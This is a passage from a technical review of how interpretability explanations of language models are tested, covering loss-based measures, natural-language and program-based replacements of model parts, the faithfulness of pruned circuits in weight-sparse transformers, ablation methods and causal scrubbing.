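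A high percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.30 nats, ablation raises it to 7.30, and the explanation gives 2.55. The loss recovered is 4.75 / 5.00, or 95 per cent. But the explanation's loss is still 0.25 nats above the intact model's, so its perplexity is 28 per cent higher (12.8 compared with 10.0).

The percentage is high because the explanation is compared with a model so damaged by ablation that its loss, 7.30, is close to the 7.6 that a uniform guess over 2,048 tokens would give. If a gentler ablation raised the loss to just 2.80, the same explanation would score 50 per cent, though its excess loss would still be 0.25 nats.

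### How much training the loss is worth

An excess loss of 0.25 nats is hard to judge without knowing how much training it takes to gain that much. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, therefore asked how much computing power one would need to train a language model with the same loss as the explained model. (Leo Gao is also the first author of the sparse-circuit work.)

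"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, five-sixths of the way through its layers. Replacing the residual stream there with the autoencoder's reconstruction recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but the resulting loss was equal to that of a model trained with only 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The first figure is high because loss recovered is measured against setting the residual stream to zero. That removes everything the earlier layers have computed and ruins the predictions, so even a poor reconstruction scores well.

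Few researchers have reported this measure since. The main later figures come from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026). In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, and removing the unimportant ones should then do no harm. For each resulting loss, they used the original model's training curve to find how far through training the model had reached the same loss.

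| Subcomponents in use | Loss (nats) | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Because loss falls slowly late in training, an excess loss of 0.01 nats is equivalent to training with almost 18 per cent less compute, and 0.13 nats to training with nearly three-quarters less. Bushnaq and colleagues retained the equivalent of 8 to 27 per cent of the original training compute. They consider this a good result next to the 10 per cent for GPT-4, since they replaced a whole model rather than one layer. They caution that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

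Neither result tests labels, because the autoencoder computes its features from GPT-4's real activations and the subcomponents are pieces of the original weights. Replacing the features or subcomponents with written descriptions would normally raise the loss further, so these figures are closer to an upper limit on how well labels for those units could perform.

The compute measure is also hard to apply to weight-sparse transformers. They start training fully dense, so an early checkpoint has more nonzero weights than the finished model. A fair comparison would require training separate sparse models with less compute.

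### A layer rewritten in sentences

Testing written labels requires predicting activations from the labels alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small public dense model, in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

They first replaced the MLP block of the sixth layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to give the same outputs as the block. The transcoder had 32,768 units, called latents, and only the 32 strongest could be active at any token. A language model then wrote a one-sentence description of each latent, based on passages where that latent was active. The transcoder also had a direct linear path from input to output, which these descriptions did not cover.

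Next, they replaced the part of the transcoder that computes the latents with a simulator, the language model Llama 3 8B. For each latent, the simulator received the description and a passage with its last token marked, and rated from 0 to 9 how well the token fitted the description. They averaged the ten possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it. They then rescaled these predictions, kept the 32 largest, and passed them through the rest of the transcoder and on into Pythia.

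The intact model had a loss of about 3.19 nats on the test prompts. Using the transcoder without any written descriptions already raised the loss to that of a version of Pythia trained on 25 per cent of the data. Simulating every latent raised it further, to that of a version trained on only 10 to 15 per cent. Setting the block's output to zero gave about the same loss, so the descriptions recovered almost none of the block's contribution. Simulating a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of the same layer gave a similar result.

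When Paulo and Belrose simulated only the latents with the best descriptions, the loss was still about as high as when they zeroed those latents. Simulating randomly chosen latents gave a higher loss than zeroing them, so the loss recovered was negative.

The main cause was false alarms. On average, the simulator classified only about 80 per cent of inactive latents as inactive. Each token has 32 active latents and 32,736 inactive ones, so this error rate produces about 6,500 false alarms per token. Even at 99 per cent, there would be about 330, ten times the number of active latents.

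A label can pass an ordinary test and still have this problem. Paulo and Belrose ranked descriptions by scoring them on 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. If a label is right on 90 per cent of each group, 90 per cent of its positive predictions in that test are correct. But the average latent is active at only 1 token in 1,024, so in ordinary text the same label would give more than 100 false alarms for every correct detection.

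Gao and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in 2024. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "stop" still got a high score under an existing method, because it covered all the right cases along with many wrong ones. They expected the problem to worsen in larger autoencoders, whose features are more specific.

The rescaling step was meant to control the false alarms. It adjusted each latent's predictions to be nonzero as often as the real activations and to have the same spread of values. For an average latent, only about 10 predictions out of 10,000 could stay above zero. This removed most false alarms but also many correct detections. Without the rescaling, the loss was as bad as a barely trained model's.

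The rewritten model did beat zeroing when the researchers matched the predictions to the real activations on the test prompts. This is weaker evidence, because the matching uses information about the prompts that the descriptions should have provided. The researchers expected calibrating on 100,000 prompts to have a similar benefit, but the original 10,000 had already required 327 million separate predictions.

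False alarms may be less of a problem in weight-sparse transformers, which keep the largest quarter of activations at each location. If a node is active at 1 token in 4, a label that is right for 90 per cent of active tokens and 90 per cent of inactive ones gives 3 correct detections for every false alarm. However, far more nodes are active at once, and the explanation must also predict their values correctly.

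### Better replacements in 2026

Explanations written as programs have done better than those written as sentences, at least for attention. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model study each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories and write a Python function that predicts them from the text. This produced 1,664 functions, one for every head in four models, for about $150.

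They then ran three of the models (GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama 3B) with some of the real attention patterns replaced by the functions' predictions. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, which is an increase in loss of about 0.15 nats. Replacing only 5 to 10 per cent of the heads with functions of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent, so it mattered which function replaced which head.

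This is a clear improvement on the Pythia result, but it covers the easiest quarter of heads, because Hayes and colleagues first replaced the heads that their functions fit best. None of the models has a good function for every head. In TinyLlama, switching off up to about a quarter of all heads did no more damage than replacing them. The researchers suspect that many of these heads mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. In GPT-2 and Llama 3B, replacing heads did less damage than switching them off at every level tested, though the loss rose as more heads were replaced.

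A function also predicts only how much each token attends to each earlier token. The content that the head copies still comes from the model's own weights. The function works directly from the text, so it doesn't explain how earlier layers produce the queries and keys.

Another approach, the natural language autoencoder, doesn't use fixed labels. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes it as two language models, one that turns an activation into a description in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) contrasts this with sparse autoencoders, whose features get their names only after training. In a natural language autoencoder, the English text itself has to contain the information needed to rebuild the activation.

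These descriptions can be surprisingly detailed. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied the method to layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a dense model, and tested it on material including essays by writers from nine native-language backgrounds. When asked to identify hidden attributes such as the writer's native language, Qwen3-8B did better with descriptions of 4 to 8 activations than with the text itself for almost every wording of the question.

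The training rewards a small error in the rebuilt activation rather than a low next-token loss. More importantly, each description applies to one activation at one token, and producing it requires running the original model up to that layer. The description can show what the model has represented at that point, but it can't replace the layers that computed it. Fixed labels that predict activations on new text would be much more useful for the loss test.

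### Why good labels can fail together

When researchers test a single label, they leave the rest of the model intact, so the replaced part gets correct inputs and later layers get only one wrong value. When they test many labels together, each layer receives the errors of the layers before it.

Errors that are each too small to matter can combine at a neuron. Suppose a neuron's input should be −2, where its output is close to zero. One faulty label adds 1.5, which brings the input to −0.5 and changes the output by only about 0.1. If a second faulty label also adds 1.5, the input rises to 1 and the output changes by about 0.9 in total, so the neuron is active when it should be off.

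Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, observed this accumulation of errors in GPT-2 Small. They replaced each of its 48 attention and MLP matrices with a product of two sparse matrices, fitting each product separately to imitate the original matrix. With all 48 replacements, the loss was 3.90 nats. They then adjusted the remaining nonzero values together to reduce the next-token loss to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a weight-sparse model trained from scratch with a similar number of nonzero weights.

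Part of the 0.46-nat improvement may come from adapting GPT-2 to the web text used, but an improvement this large suggests that separate fitting left many errors that joint fitting could correct. Training an explanation on the loss in the same way would be risky, because it could become a good predictor that no longer describes the original model.

Parts can also compensate for one another. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one may raise the loss by only 0.001 nats, while removing both raises it by 0.5. Each neuron would then appear useless when tested alone, but an explanation that left out both would fail badly. Conversely, if two inputs to a neuron cancel, an error in one input's label does damage that a matching error in the other's would undo.

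To separate these effects, let $c_i$ be the rise in loss from replacing part $i$ alone, and let $c_{ij}$ be the extra rise from replacing $i$ and $j$ together, beyond $c_i + c_j$. The rise from replacing everything is then

$$\Delta L = \sum_i c_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij} + \cdots$$

where the dots stand for the effects of larger groups. Testing labels one at a time measures only the first sum. Suppose there are 1,000 parts and each replacement costs 0.0001 nats, for a total of 0.1 nats. There are 499,500 pairs, so if the average pair costs an extra 0.000002 nats, the pairs add another 1.0 nats. An effect that small is barely above the level at which numerical noise swamps the measurement in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*.

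There is some evidence that combinations matter this much in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the most harmful ways of fully or partly removing subcomponents that their method considered unimportant. The damage, measured as KL divergence, was 0.83 nats after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. They doubt that a good explanation has to withstand every such combination, since the search looks for the worst case. But the result shows that removing parts in the wrong combination can do severe damage even when ordinary removal of those parts is harmless.

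### The joint test on a weight-sparse model

A joint replacement test would run all the labels at once. The Python functions that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim wrote for single weights already allow a simple version. Each function $f_k$ is true at the tokens where weight $w_k$ should matter. For a set $S$ of labelled weights, one would use

$$w_k \;\to\; w_k\, f_k(t) \qquad \text{for every } k \text{ in } S$$

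at each token $t$, so that every labelled weight is switched off wherever its function is false. The excess loss on unseen text would then show how well the functions work together. This would be cheap, because checking a token with a Python function takes far less computation than asking a language model to rate it.

If 1,000 such weights each reduced the loss by 0.0004 nats, and each function failed to reproduce 10 per cent of its weight's effect, the excess loss would be 0.04 nats, assuming the errors were additive. A much higher measured excess would mean that the labels interfere with one another.

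This version tests only whether an explanation predicts when each weight matters, since the weight and its source node's activation keep their real values. A complete test would also replace the activations with predicted numbers. For example, the label for the channel that tracks list depth would have to supply the share of tokens so far that are opening brackets.

If every node label predicts its node directly from the text, the test doesn't use the connections between nodes, and the edge labels could all be wrong without affecting the loss. To test the edges, one would compute each node from the predicted values of earlier nodes, using only the edge labels, from the tokens to the logits. Small errors could then build up over eight layers, as they could in a real replacement for the model.

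No published study appears to have run either version on a weight-sparse transformer. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test one weight at a time. Gao and colleagues replace many nodes at once in their task circuits, but they replace them with averages and test only choices between two options.

Researchers could already run a partial test on the Python model. They could take the roughly 15 per cent of nonzero weights that have reliable labels, replace them all together with the functions their labels describe, and leave the other weights unchanged. They could also plot the excess loss as the replaced share grows. Zeroing the same weights would show how much the labels contribute, and swapping labels between weights would show whether each weight needs its own label. Hayes and colleagues used both comparisons, and the TinyLlama results show why they are necessary.

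The full test would currently fail because there are no labels to substitute for the other 85 per cent. Once the labels exist, somebody will have to decide how much excess loss is acceptable. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, an excess loss of 0.01 nats corresponded to 18 per cent of the training compute, so a limit of 0.1 nats would be far too high for a claim of full interpretability.

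### What the average loss hides

A tiny excess loss, like the average effect of a single weight, can hide large errors at rare tokens. If an explanation is 5 nats worse than the model at 1 token in 10,000 and matches it everywhere else, its average excess loss is only 0.0005 nats. At those rare tokens, the explanation gives the correct token less than one-hundredth of the probability the model gives it.

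Medians are even less sensitive to such failures. Paulo and Belrose reported the median change in loss because a few prompts had very large changes. This makes their comparison more stable, but if 99 tokens have an excess loss of 0.01 nats and one has 5 nats, the median is 0.01 nats and the mean is about 0.06. A test of a complete explanation should therefore report the mean and list the tokens with the largest errors.

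Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose that in some context the next token is A half the time and B the other half. The model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, while the explanation gives A 0.3 and B 0.7. Both have the same average loss, so the excess loss is zero, even though the explanation reverses the model's prediction.

The KL divergence would reveal this. With $p$ for the model's probabilities and $q$ for the explanation's, it is

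$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

summed over all possible next tokens $y$. In the example it is 0.34 nats. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so improvements at one token can't make up for mistakes at another.

The KL divergence also penalises an explanation that corrects the model's mistakes. The bracket-counting model closes long nested lists with too few brackets. An explanation that closed them correctly would have a lower loss than the model, so it would do better on the loss test even though it would be wrong about what the model does.

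Finally, the result depends on the choice of text. A replacement may work well on typical text by being inaccurate on other inputs. Yan and colleagues fitted sparse replacements for one GPT-2 matrix in two ways, to match either the matrix itself or its outputs on sample text. With three-quarters of the entries removed, the version fitted to sample text was most accurate on the most common inputs. It gave a lower loss than the other version but was further from the original matrix, with a relative error of 0.415 compared with 0.366.

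Labels written from typical text could have the same weakness. A function that is true at `import` and `from` may describe a weight perfectly on Python code, but nobody knows whether the weight also matters when "from" appears in ordinary English. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the Python model's loss rises from 2.34 nats on Python to 4.50 on French Wikipedia. A full explanation should reproduce the model's bad predictions on French too, because the model still performs a definite computation there.

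## Whether an explanation matches the model's own computation

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions exactly and still describe the wrong algorithm. In a forum comment, Lange imagines two models that multiply any two numbers perfectly. One might add up $y$ copies of $x$, while the other uses the method children learn in school. Their outputs are the same on every input, so neither the loss nor the KL divergence distinguishes the two methods. An engineer who wants to change one step of the calculation needs to know which method the model uses.

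A cross-layer transcoder, a sparse and more readable network that stands in for a model's MLP blocks, can also match the model's behaviour without computing it the same way. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this on a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could turn the model's multi-step computations into sums of single steps.

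A faithful explanation can leave out details. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe the aim of mechanistic interpretability as finding algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's low-level details. An explanation may merge two redundant nodes, for example, but it shouldn't include a step that the model doesn't take. Jacob Drori tested whether the task circuits of weight-sparse models meet this standard.

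### Drori's models and tasks

For *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori trained four two-layer models on SimpleStories, using two billion tokens for each. He used Gao and colleagues' training method with small changes.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
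| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

The models have different numbers of nonzero weights, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity. This affects only Drori's comparison of circuit sizes, not his tests of faithfulness.

Drori used three tasks in English. In the pronoun task, the model reads a text such as "when leo ran to the beach," and has to continue with "he" or "she". The names are the five most common male and five most common female ones in the stories. In the indirect-object task, the text has two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", and the right continuation is "him" because the pronoun refers to the first name. In the question task, the model has to end a short sentence with a question mark or a full stop. He kept only sentences on which the dense model did well, which may favour that model in the comparison.

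At a given loss, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model for pronouns and indirect objects. For questions, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. The advantage Gao and colleagues found on Python therefore mostly carries over to English stories.

The circuits also look easy to read. In the indirect-object circuit, some value channels respond to male or female names. An attention head attends most strongly to the beginning of the text, where the first name is, and copies that name's gender forward. A later node makes "him" less likely if the name is female. This is a plausible account of how a model could do the task, but Drori inferred it from activations in the pruned model. His other experiments cast doubt on whether the intact model works the same way.

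### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori changed the pronoun task so that the target word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The text "when rita went to the woods," should then continue with "when". English has no such rule, and the model had no reason to learn it. Pruning nevertheless found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, so it typically gave the target word a probability above 95 per cent. This was the ordinary loss, calculated over the whole vocabulary rather than just the two candidate words.

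An optimiser that prunes a model may be able to construct a circuit for a task that the model never learned. The model presumably already has some of the pieces, such as nodes that distinguish male names from female ones and nodes that make "is" or "when" more likely in ordinary sentences. Pruning can combine these in new ways, because removing a node changes the values of the nodes that take input from it. There are also more than $10^{87}$ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 10,000, which gives the optimiser an enormous number of possible circuits.

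The real pronoun task needs only about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Drori finds this difference somewhat reassuring but worries that the nonsense task can be done with such a small circuit at all. The same comparison would be a useful control for the 20 Python tasks. If made-up tasks needed circuits nearly as small as the real ones, a small circuit would be weak evidence of a learned mechanism.

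Drori cites earlier research in which masking parts of a network with random weights gave good performance on vision tasks. One commenter compared this to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one works as a screw, which wouldn't prove that a screw's shape reveals nothing about its purpose. The commenter was thinking of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a finding that random networks contain small parts that learn well when trained alone. Drori replied that those parts are trained, unlike the ones in the research he had cited, and the commenter agreed. The analogy still illustrates how a part can be usable for a task even if the model doesn't use it that way.

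### Missing attention and changed nodes

One of Drori's pronoun circuits omits an important step. The circuit uses a single attention head, which in the intact model attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit has no query or key nodes, so all attention scores are equal and the head averages over the text instead.

The circuit still works because its value channels respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. Suppose the name is one of eight tokens, and a value channel is 4 at the name and 0 elsewhere. If the head gives the name 90 per cent of its attention, it outputs 3.6. With equal attention to all eight tokens, it outputs 0.5, but the sign is the same, so later parts of the circuit can still use it to determine the gender.

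The circuit correctly shows what information the head moves but leaves out how the head finds it. This omission could lead to wrong predictions in longer texts. For example, if a story mentions both Leo and Mia, an average mixes their genders, while a head that attends to one name can keep them separate.

Other nodes have different meanings in the pruned and intact models. One node in layer 0 is negative on female names after pruning, but in the intact model it is positive on male names. A missing input could explain this. Suppose the node receives −2 from female names and +2 from all names. In the intact model, it is 0 on female names and 2 on male names. If pruning removes the second input, it is −2 on female names and 0 on male names. The difference between the genders is still 2, which is all the task requires, but the node now responds to female names instead of male names, so its label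 changes.

Mean ablation might not prevent this. If 1 token in 50 is a name, the missing input averages only 0.04, so replacing it with that average has nearly the same effect as setting it to zero.

Two of Drori's other examples are more serious. One node in the pruned indirect-object circuit records the gender of the first name and adjusts the logit of "him" accordingly. In the intact model, the node's value at the last token doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't be making this adjustment. Another node detects questions in the pruned model, but in the intact model its value at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question.

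### The wrong rule for choosing a pronoun

A circuit can also get the right answers on its task by following a different rule from the model. Drori pruned for the indirect-object task using only texts in which the two names had opposite genders. On these texts, two rules always agree:

- Choose the pronoun that matches the first name.
- Choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

The first-name rule and the second-name rule disagree when both names have the same gender. If Alex is male in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first-name rule gives "him" and the second-name rule gives "her".

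The intact model with 3,072 channels did the task correctly on 89 per cent of opposite-gender texts and 81 per cent of same-gender ones. It must therefore rely mainly on the first name, though the lower figure suggests the second may have a small influence.

Drori ran the pruning procedure on this model 100 times, with different random starting points and data orders. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15 nats, the target Gao and colleagues used. On same-gender texts, many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero, so they implemented only the second-name rule.

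Including same-gender texts in the pruning data would rule out this mistake. But Drori knew which two rules to compare, and someone studying a more complicated behaviour may not think of the right alternative. He is also concerned because runs with identical settings produced circuits that behave very differently on unfamiliar text. The circuits all meet the loss target, but they can't all describe the same model accurately.

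### How layer normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Part of the explanation may be layer normalisation, a step that keeps the numbers in a transformer at a steady scale. Before each block reads the residual stream, and again before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by its typical size. In the version that Gao and colleagues use, each of the $n$ channels becomes

$$\hat{r}_c = \frac{r_c}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k^2}}$$

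The denominator is the root mean square, or RMS, of all channels. If pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the stream, the RMS falls, and dividing by it makes the remaining values larger.

Suppose 20 nodes each contribute 0.1 towards the right token, for a total signal of 2, and the RMS is 10. After normalisation, the signal is 0.2. A pruned circuit that keeps only two of these nodes has a signal of 0.2 before normalisation. If pruning also reduces the RMS from 10 to 1, the signal after normalisation is still 0.2. The two nodes then appear to do the whole task, although they supplied only a tenth of the signal in the intact model.

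Drori found that the RMS after the last layer was indeed smaller in pruned models. He then repeated the pruning with frozen normalisation. For each batch of text, he ran the intact model, saved the numbers it divided by, and used the same numbers in the pruned model. With those numbers fixed, the two nodes in the example would produce a signal of only 0.02.

Freezing made the circuits much larger at any given loss, which suggests that the smaller circuits had depended on the amplification. On unfamiliar same-gender texts, the new circuits did better for the model with 3,072 channels but worse for the one with 1,024. Drori notes that he chose the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them in all 100 runs, so one lucky or unlucky choice could have affected the whole comparison.

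He thinks freezing is right in principle, but freezing alone evidently doesn't make circuits faithful. It also leaves other ways to amplify a signal. For example, Gao and colleagues' procedure rescales logits, which can turn a weak preference for the right token into a confident one.

### How far Drori's results reach

Drori says his results show a flaw in the pruning algorithm but provide little evidence about whether sparse training is promising. A sparse model may have simple mechanisms that a better search would find. He suggests choosing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning procedure to score well on it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits than dense ones. Until someone does this, it is uncertain how much of the 16-fold difference on the Python tasks would remain.

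The results also don't show that the published OpenAI circuits are wrong. Drori's models are small, he looked closely at circuits from only one of them, and he used zero ablation, while Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. The bracket-counting circuit has stronger support than Drori's circuits because it predicted mistakes that the intact model then made.

He also tried to measure faithfulness directly. He ranked the nodes in each model by how much the task loss rose when he removed each one, then counted how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits he examined scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no clear meaning. He suspects that they only keep other activations in their normal range, much as a constant would, so he doubts that this is the right measure.

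### What to put in place of a removed node

The ablation method affects both the size and the faithfulness of a circuit. Drori switched to zero ablation because it gave much smaller circuits than mean ablation in nearly all of his comparisons. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation may have been more faithful, though it needed about 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name. A commenter on his post had generally found instead that mean ablation gives smaller circuits.

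*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces each removed part with the constant that gives the lowest loss. This is a sensible way to measure a part's importance, because any remaining damage must come from losing information the part carried. It also produces smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. But after Drori's results, that is no longer a clear advantage, because the constants are chosen to help the circuit.

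*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues against both zero and mean ablation. When researchers call a node irrelevant to a task, they usually mean that it carries no information the task needs, not that the model would work with the node stuck at an arbitrary number. Redwood Research therefore recommends resampling, which replaces the node's value with its value on another, randomly chosen text. The node then has a normal value that is unrelated to the current text.

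One of Drori's commenters recommends a different change, ablating only some of the nodes outside the circuit at a time and varying which ones. One can choose them at random or use an adversarial optimiser to search for the combination with the highest loss. The commenter argues that in a large network, pruning can get almost any result with few nodes by removing important nodes whose effects cancel.

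A small example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a circuit always adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and the model answers correctly if the total is positive. Outside the circuit, node U adds 3 on half of all texts and −3 on the other half, and node V always adds the opposite, so the intact model's total is always 2.

| Method | What happens to U and V | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
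| Zero ablation | Both become 0 | 0% |
| Mean ablation | Both become their average, also 0 | 0% |
| Resampling from one text | Both take their values from the same other text | 0% |
| Resampling from separate texts | Each takes its value from a different text | 25% |
| Random removal | Each has a 50% chance of becoming 0 | 25% |
| Adversarial removal, one choice for all texts | One becomes 0 and the other stays | 50% |
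| Adversarial removal, a new choice for each text | The node that helps becomes 0 | 100% |

Zero and mean ablation do not reveal that the model has two strong nodes that must stay in balance. The other methods can, but the last row shows that an adversary can be too powerful if it chooses removals separately for each text, because it can then exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit. The commenter therefore makes the adversary choose one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, and expects this to make frozen normalisation unnecessary too.

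Removing whole nodes is a lenient test, because it leaves every connection between the remaining nodes in place. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* gives an example from GPT-2. Researchers had reported that a circuit for identifying indirect objects explained 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name, but they had ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit. Connections that weren't part of the proposed circuit could still contribute if they joined heads inside it. Gao and colleagues also prune nodes, for computational simplicity, and write that pruning edges would be ideal. The problem should be smaller in their models because few of the possible edges exist.

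### What Gao and colleagues concede

Gao and colleagues list faithfulness as a limitation of their work, writing that mean ablation is "not a perfect measure of faithfulness" and that full confidence in their circuits would require some version of causal scrubbing. In an appendix, they add that their circuits are more faithful than earlier ones made of such small parts, but by no means as faithful as possible. In early experiments, resampling the nodes outside a circuit was a much harder test than mean ablation.

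They still argue that mean ablation has little downside. Setting a node to its average may put the model into a state it never enters on real text, but this matters only if the circuit depends on that node. Even then, they expect the unnatural state to hurt performance much more often than it helps, so mean ablation should, if anything, make circuits look worse than they are. They also cite their deletion test as a safeguard.

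The argument is convincing for nodes chosen without looking at the loss. But pruning compares many combinations of nodes and keeps one with a low loss, so it selects for the rare cases in which an unnatural state helps. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that such cases exist, at least with zero ablation. The deletion test is only a partial safeguard, because deleting the node that detects a name's gender would ruin the task even if the circuit uses the wrong rule after that node.

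Gao and colleagues argue more convincingly against activation patching, another common method, which swaps activations between the two prompts of a pair. In the variable-type task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping can't reveal the nodes that carry the name. Replacing a node's activation with its average over the whole training text removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes. In early experiments, activation patching gave better scores but less satisfactory circuits.

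### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test an explanation's claims about what each important node represents, as well as its claim that the other nodes are irrelevant. The researcher first writes down which nodes matter and what each one represents. The procedure then works back from the output to the input. It replaces the value of each node that matters with the node's value on a random text where, according to the explanation, it represents the same thing. Irrelevant nodes can take their values from any text. If the explanation is right, the model's performance should stay the same.

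Redwood Research illustrates this with a network that checks whether at least one of two numbers is greater than 3. In a simplified version, the test data consists of the pairs (5, 0), (0, 5), (3, 1) and (1, 3), all equally common. The right answers are yes, yes, no and no. The proposed explanation is that node A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, node B represents whether the second is, and the output is yes if either is true.

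Suppose the network instead adds the two numbers. Node A holds the first, node B holds the second, and the output is yes if their sum is greater than 4.5. The sums for the four pairs are 5, 5, 4 and 4, so the network answers all four correctly, and the explanation predicts every output.

When we scrub the pair (3, 1), A may take its value from any pair whose first number is at most 3, because A represents "no" under the explanation. Its possible values are 0, 3 and 1. By the same reasoning, B may be 0, 1 or 3. In one of the nine equally likely combinations, both nodes are 3, so the sum is 6 and the network outputs yes, although the right answer is no. The same happens for (1, 3), while the network is always right on the other two pairs. Scrubbing therefore makes the network wrong in 1 out of 18 cases on average. This shows that the explanation is false, because if the nodes held yes-or-no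 values, no swap would change the answer.

Pruning couldn't detect this error, because both nodes belong in the circuit under either explanation. The mistake is in the labels.

When Redwood Research applied the method to real networks, plausible explanations often did badly. One test used a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. Two partial explanations scored 88 and 84 per cent, on a scale where the intact model scores 100 per cent and randomly shuffled labels score 0. Combining the two into a more specific explanation lowered the score to 72 per cent. More specific explanations permit more swaps, so they are easier to refute.

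The other test concerned induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The standard explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35 per cent of the model's performance. After several corrections, such as allowing the model to compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86 per cent.

Causal scrubbing allows swaps only between texts on which the represented value is exactly the same, which is awkward for a node whose label predicts a continuous number. Redwood Research has tried a version that allows approximate matches, but this version raises unsolved conceptual problems.

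It also can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. In Drori's opposite-gender texts, the first name is male exactly when the second is female, so a node's value could be taken from the same texts whichever of the two properties the node is labelled with. Separating the properties requires replacing inputs that are irrelevant according to the explanation, such as the second name, or using other texts.

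An explanation can also pass the test without being complete. Suppose a model has a useful shortcut and other nodes that suppress it when it doesn't apply. Leaving out the suppressing nodes improves performance on texts where the shortcut works, which can hide other gaps in the explanation. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary make the explanation more specific wherever that changes the result most.

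One of the creators of causal scrubbing later called it the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, "by a pretty large margin". The same researcher doubts that anyone can explain larger models very faithfully, and writes that the poor scores were part of why the group abandoned interpretability research. According to another reply in the discussion, explanations of tiny models trained on modular arithmetic held up quite well. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is on the right track but may be too strict.

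### Consistency and specificity

Researchers have also proposed tests of whether a circuit is a good description of a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* sets out statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Li and Subramani (2026) add two properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter across different examples of a task, and specific if removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others.

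They studied five dense models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition, indirect objects and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10 per cent of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. The circuit $S$ for a task consists of the parts selected in at least half of its examples. If $C_i$ is the set of parts for example $i$, the measure of consistency is

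$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If an example uses 20 parts and 17 of them belong to the task's circuit, the reuse for that example is 85 per cent.

To test specificity, they set a circuit's parts to zero and measured how far accuracy fell. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy after removing its own circuit, minus the average fall after removing the other tasks' circuits. They did all this with two methods of estimating a part's effect, EAP-IG and RelP.

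| Parts in the circuit | Median reuse (EAP-IG, RelP) | Average specificity gap in percentage points (EAP-IG, RelP) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Circuits made of large components are consistent across examples of the same task but hardly specific to it. Removing the circuit for addition damages addition, but so does removing the circuit for an unrelated task, because the two circuits share many MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific, but different examples of the same task mostly use different neurons. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation gave similar results overall.

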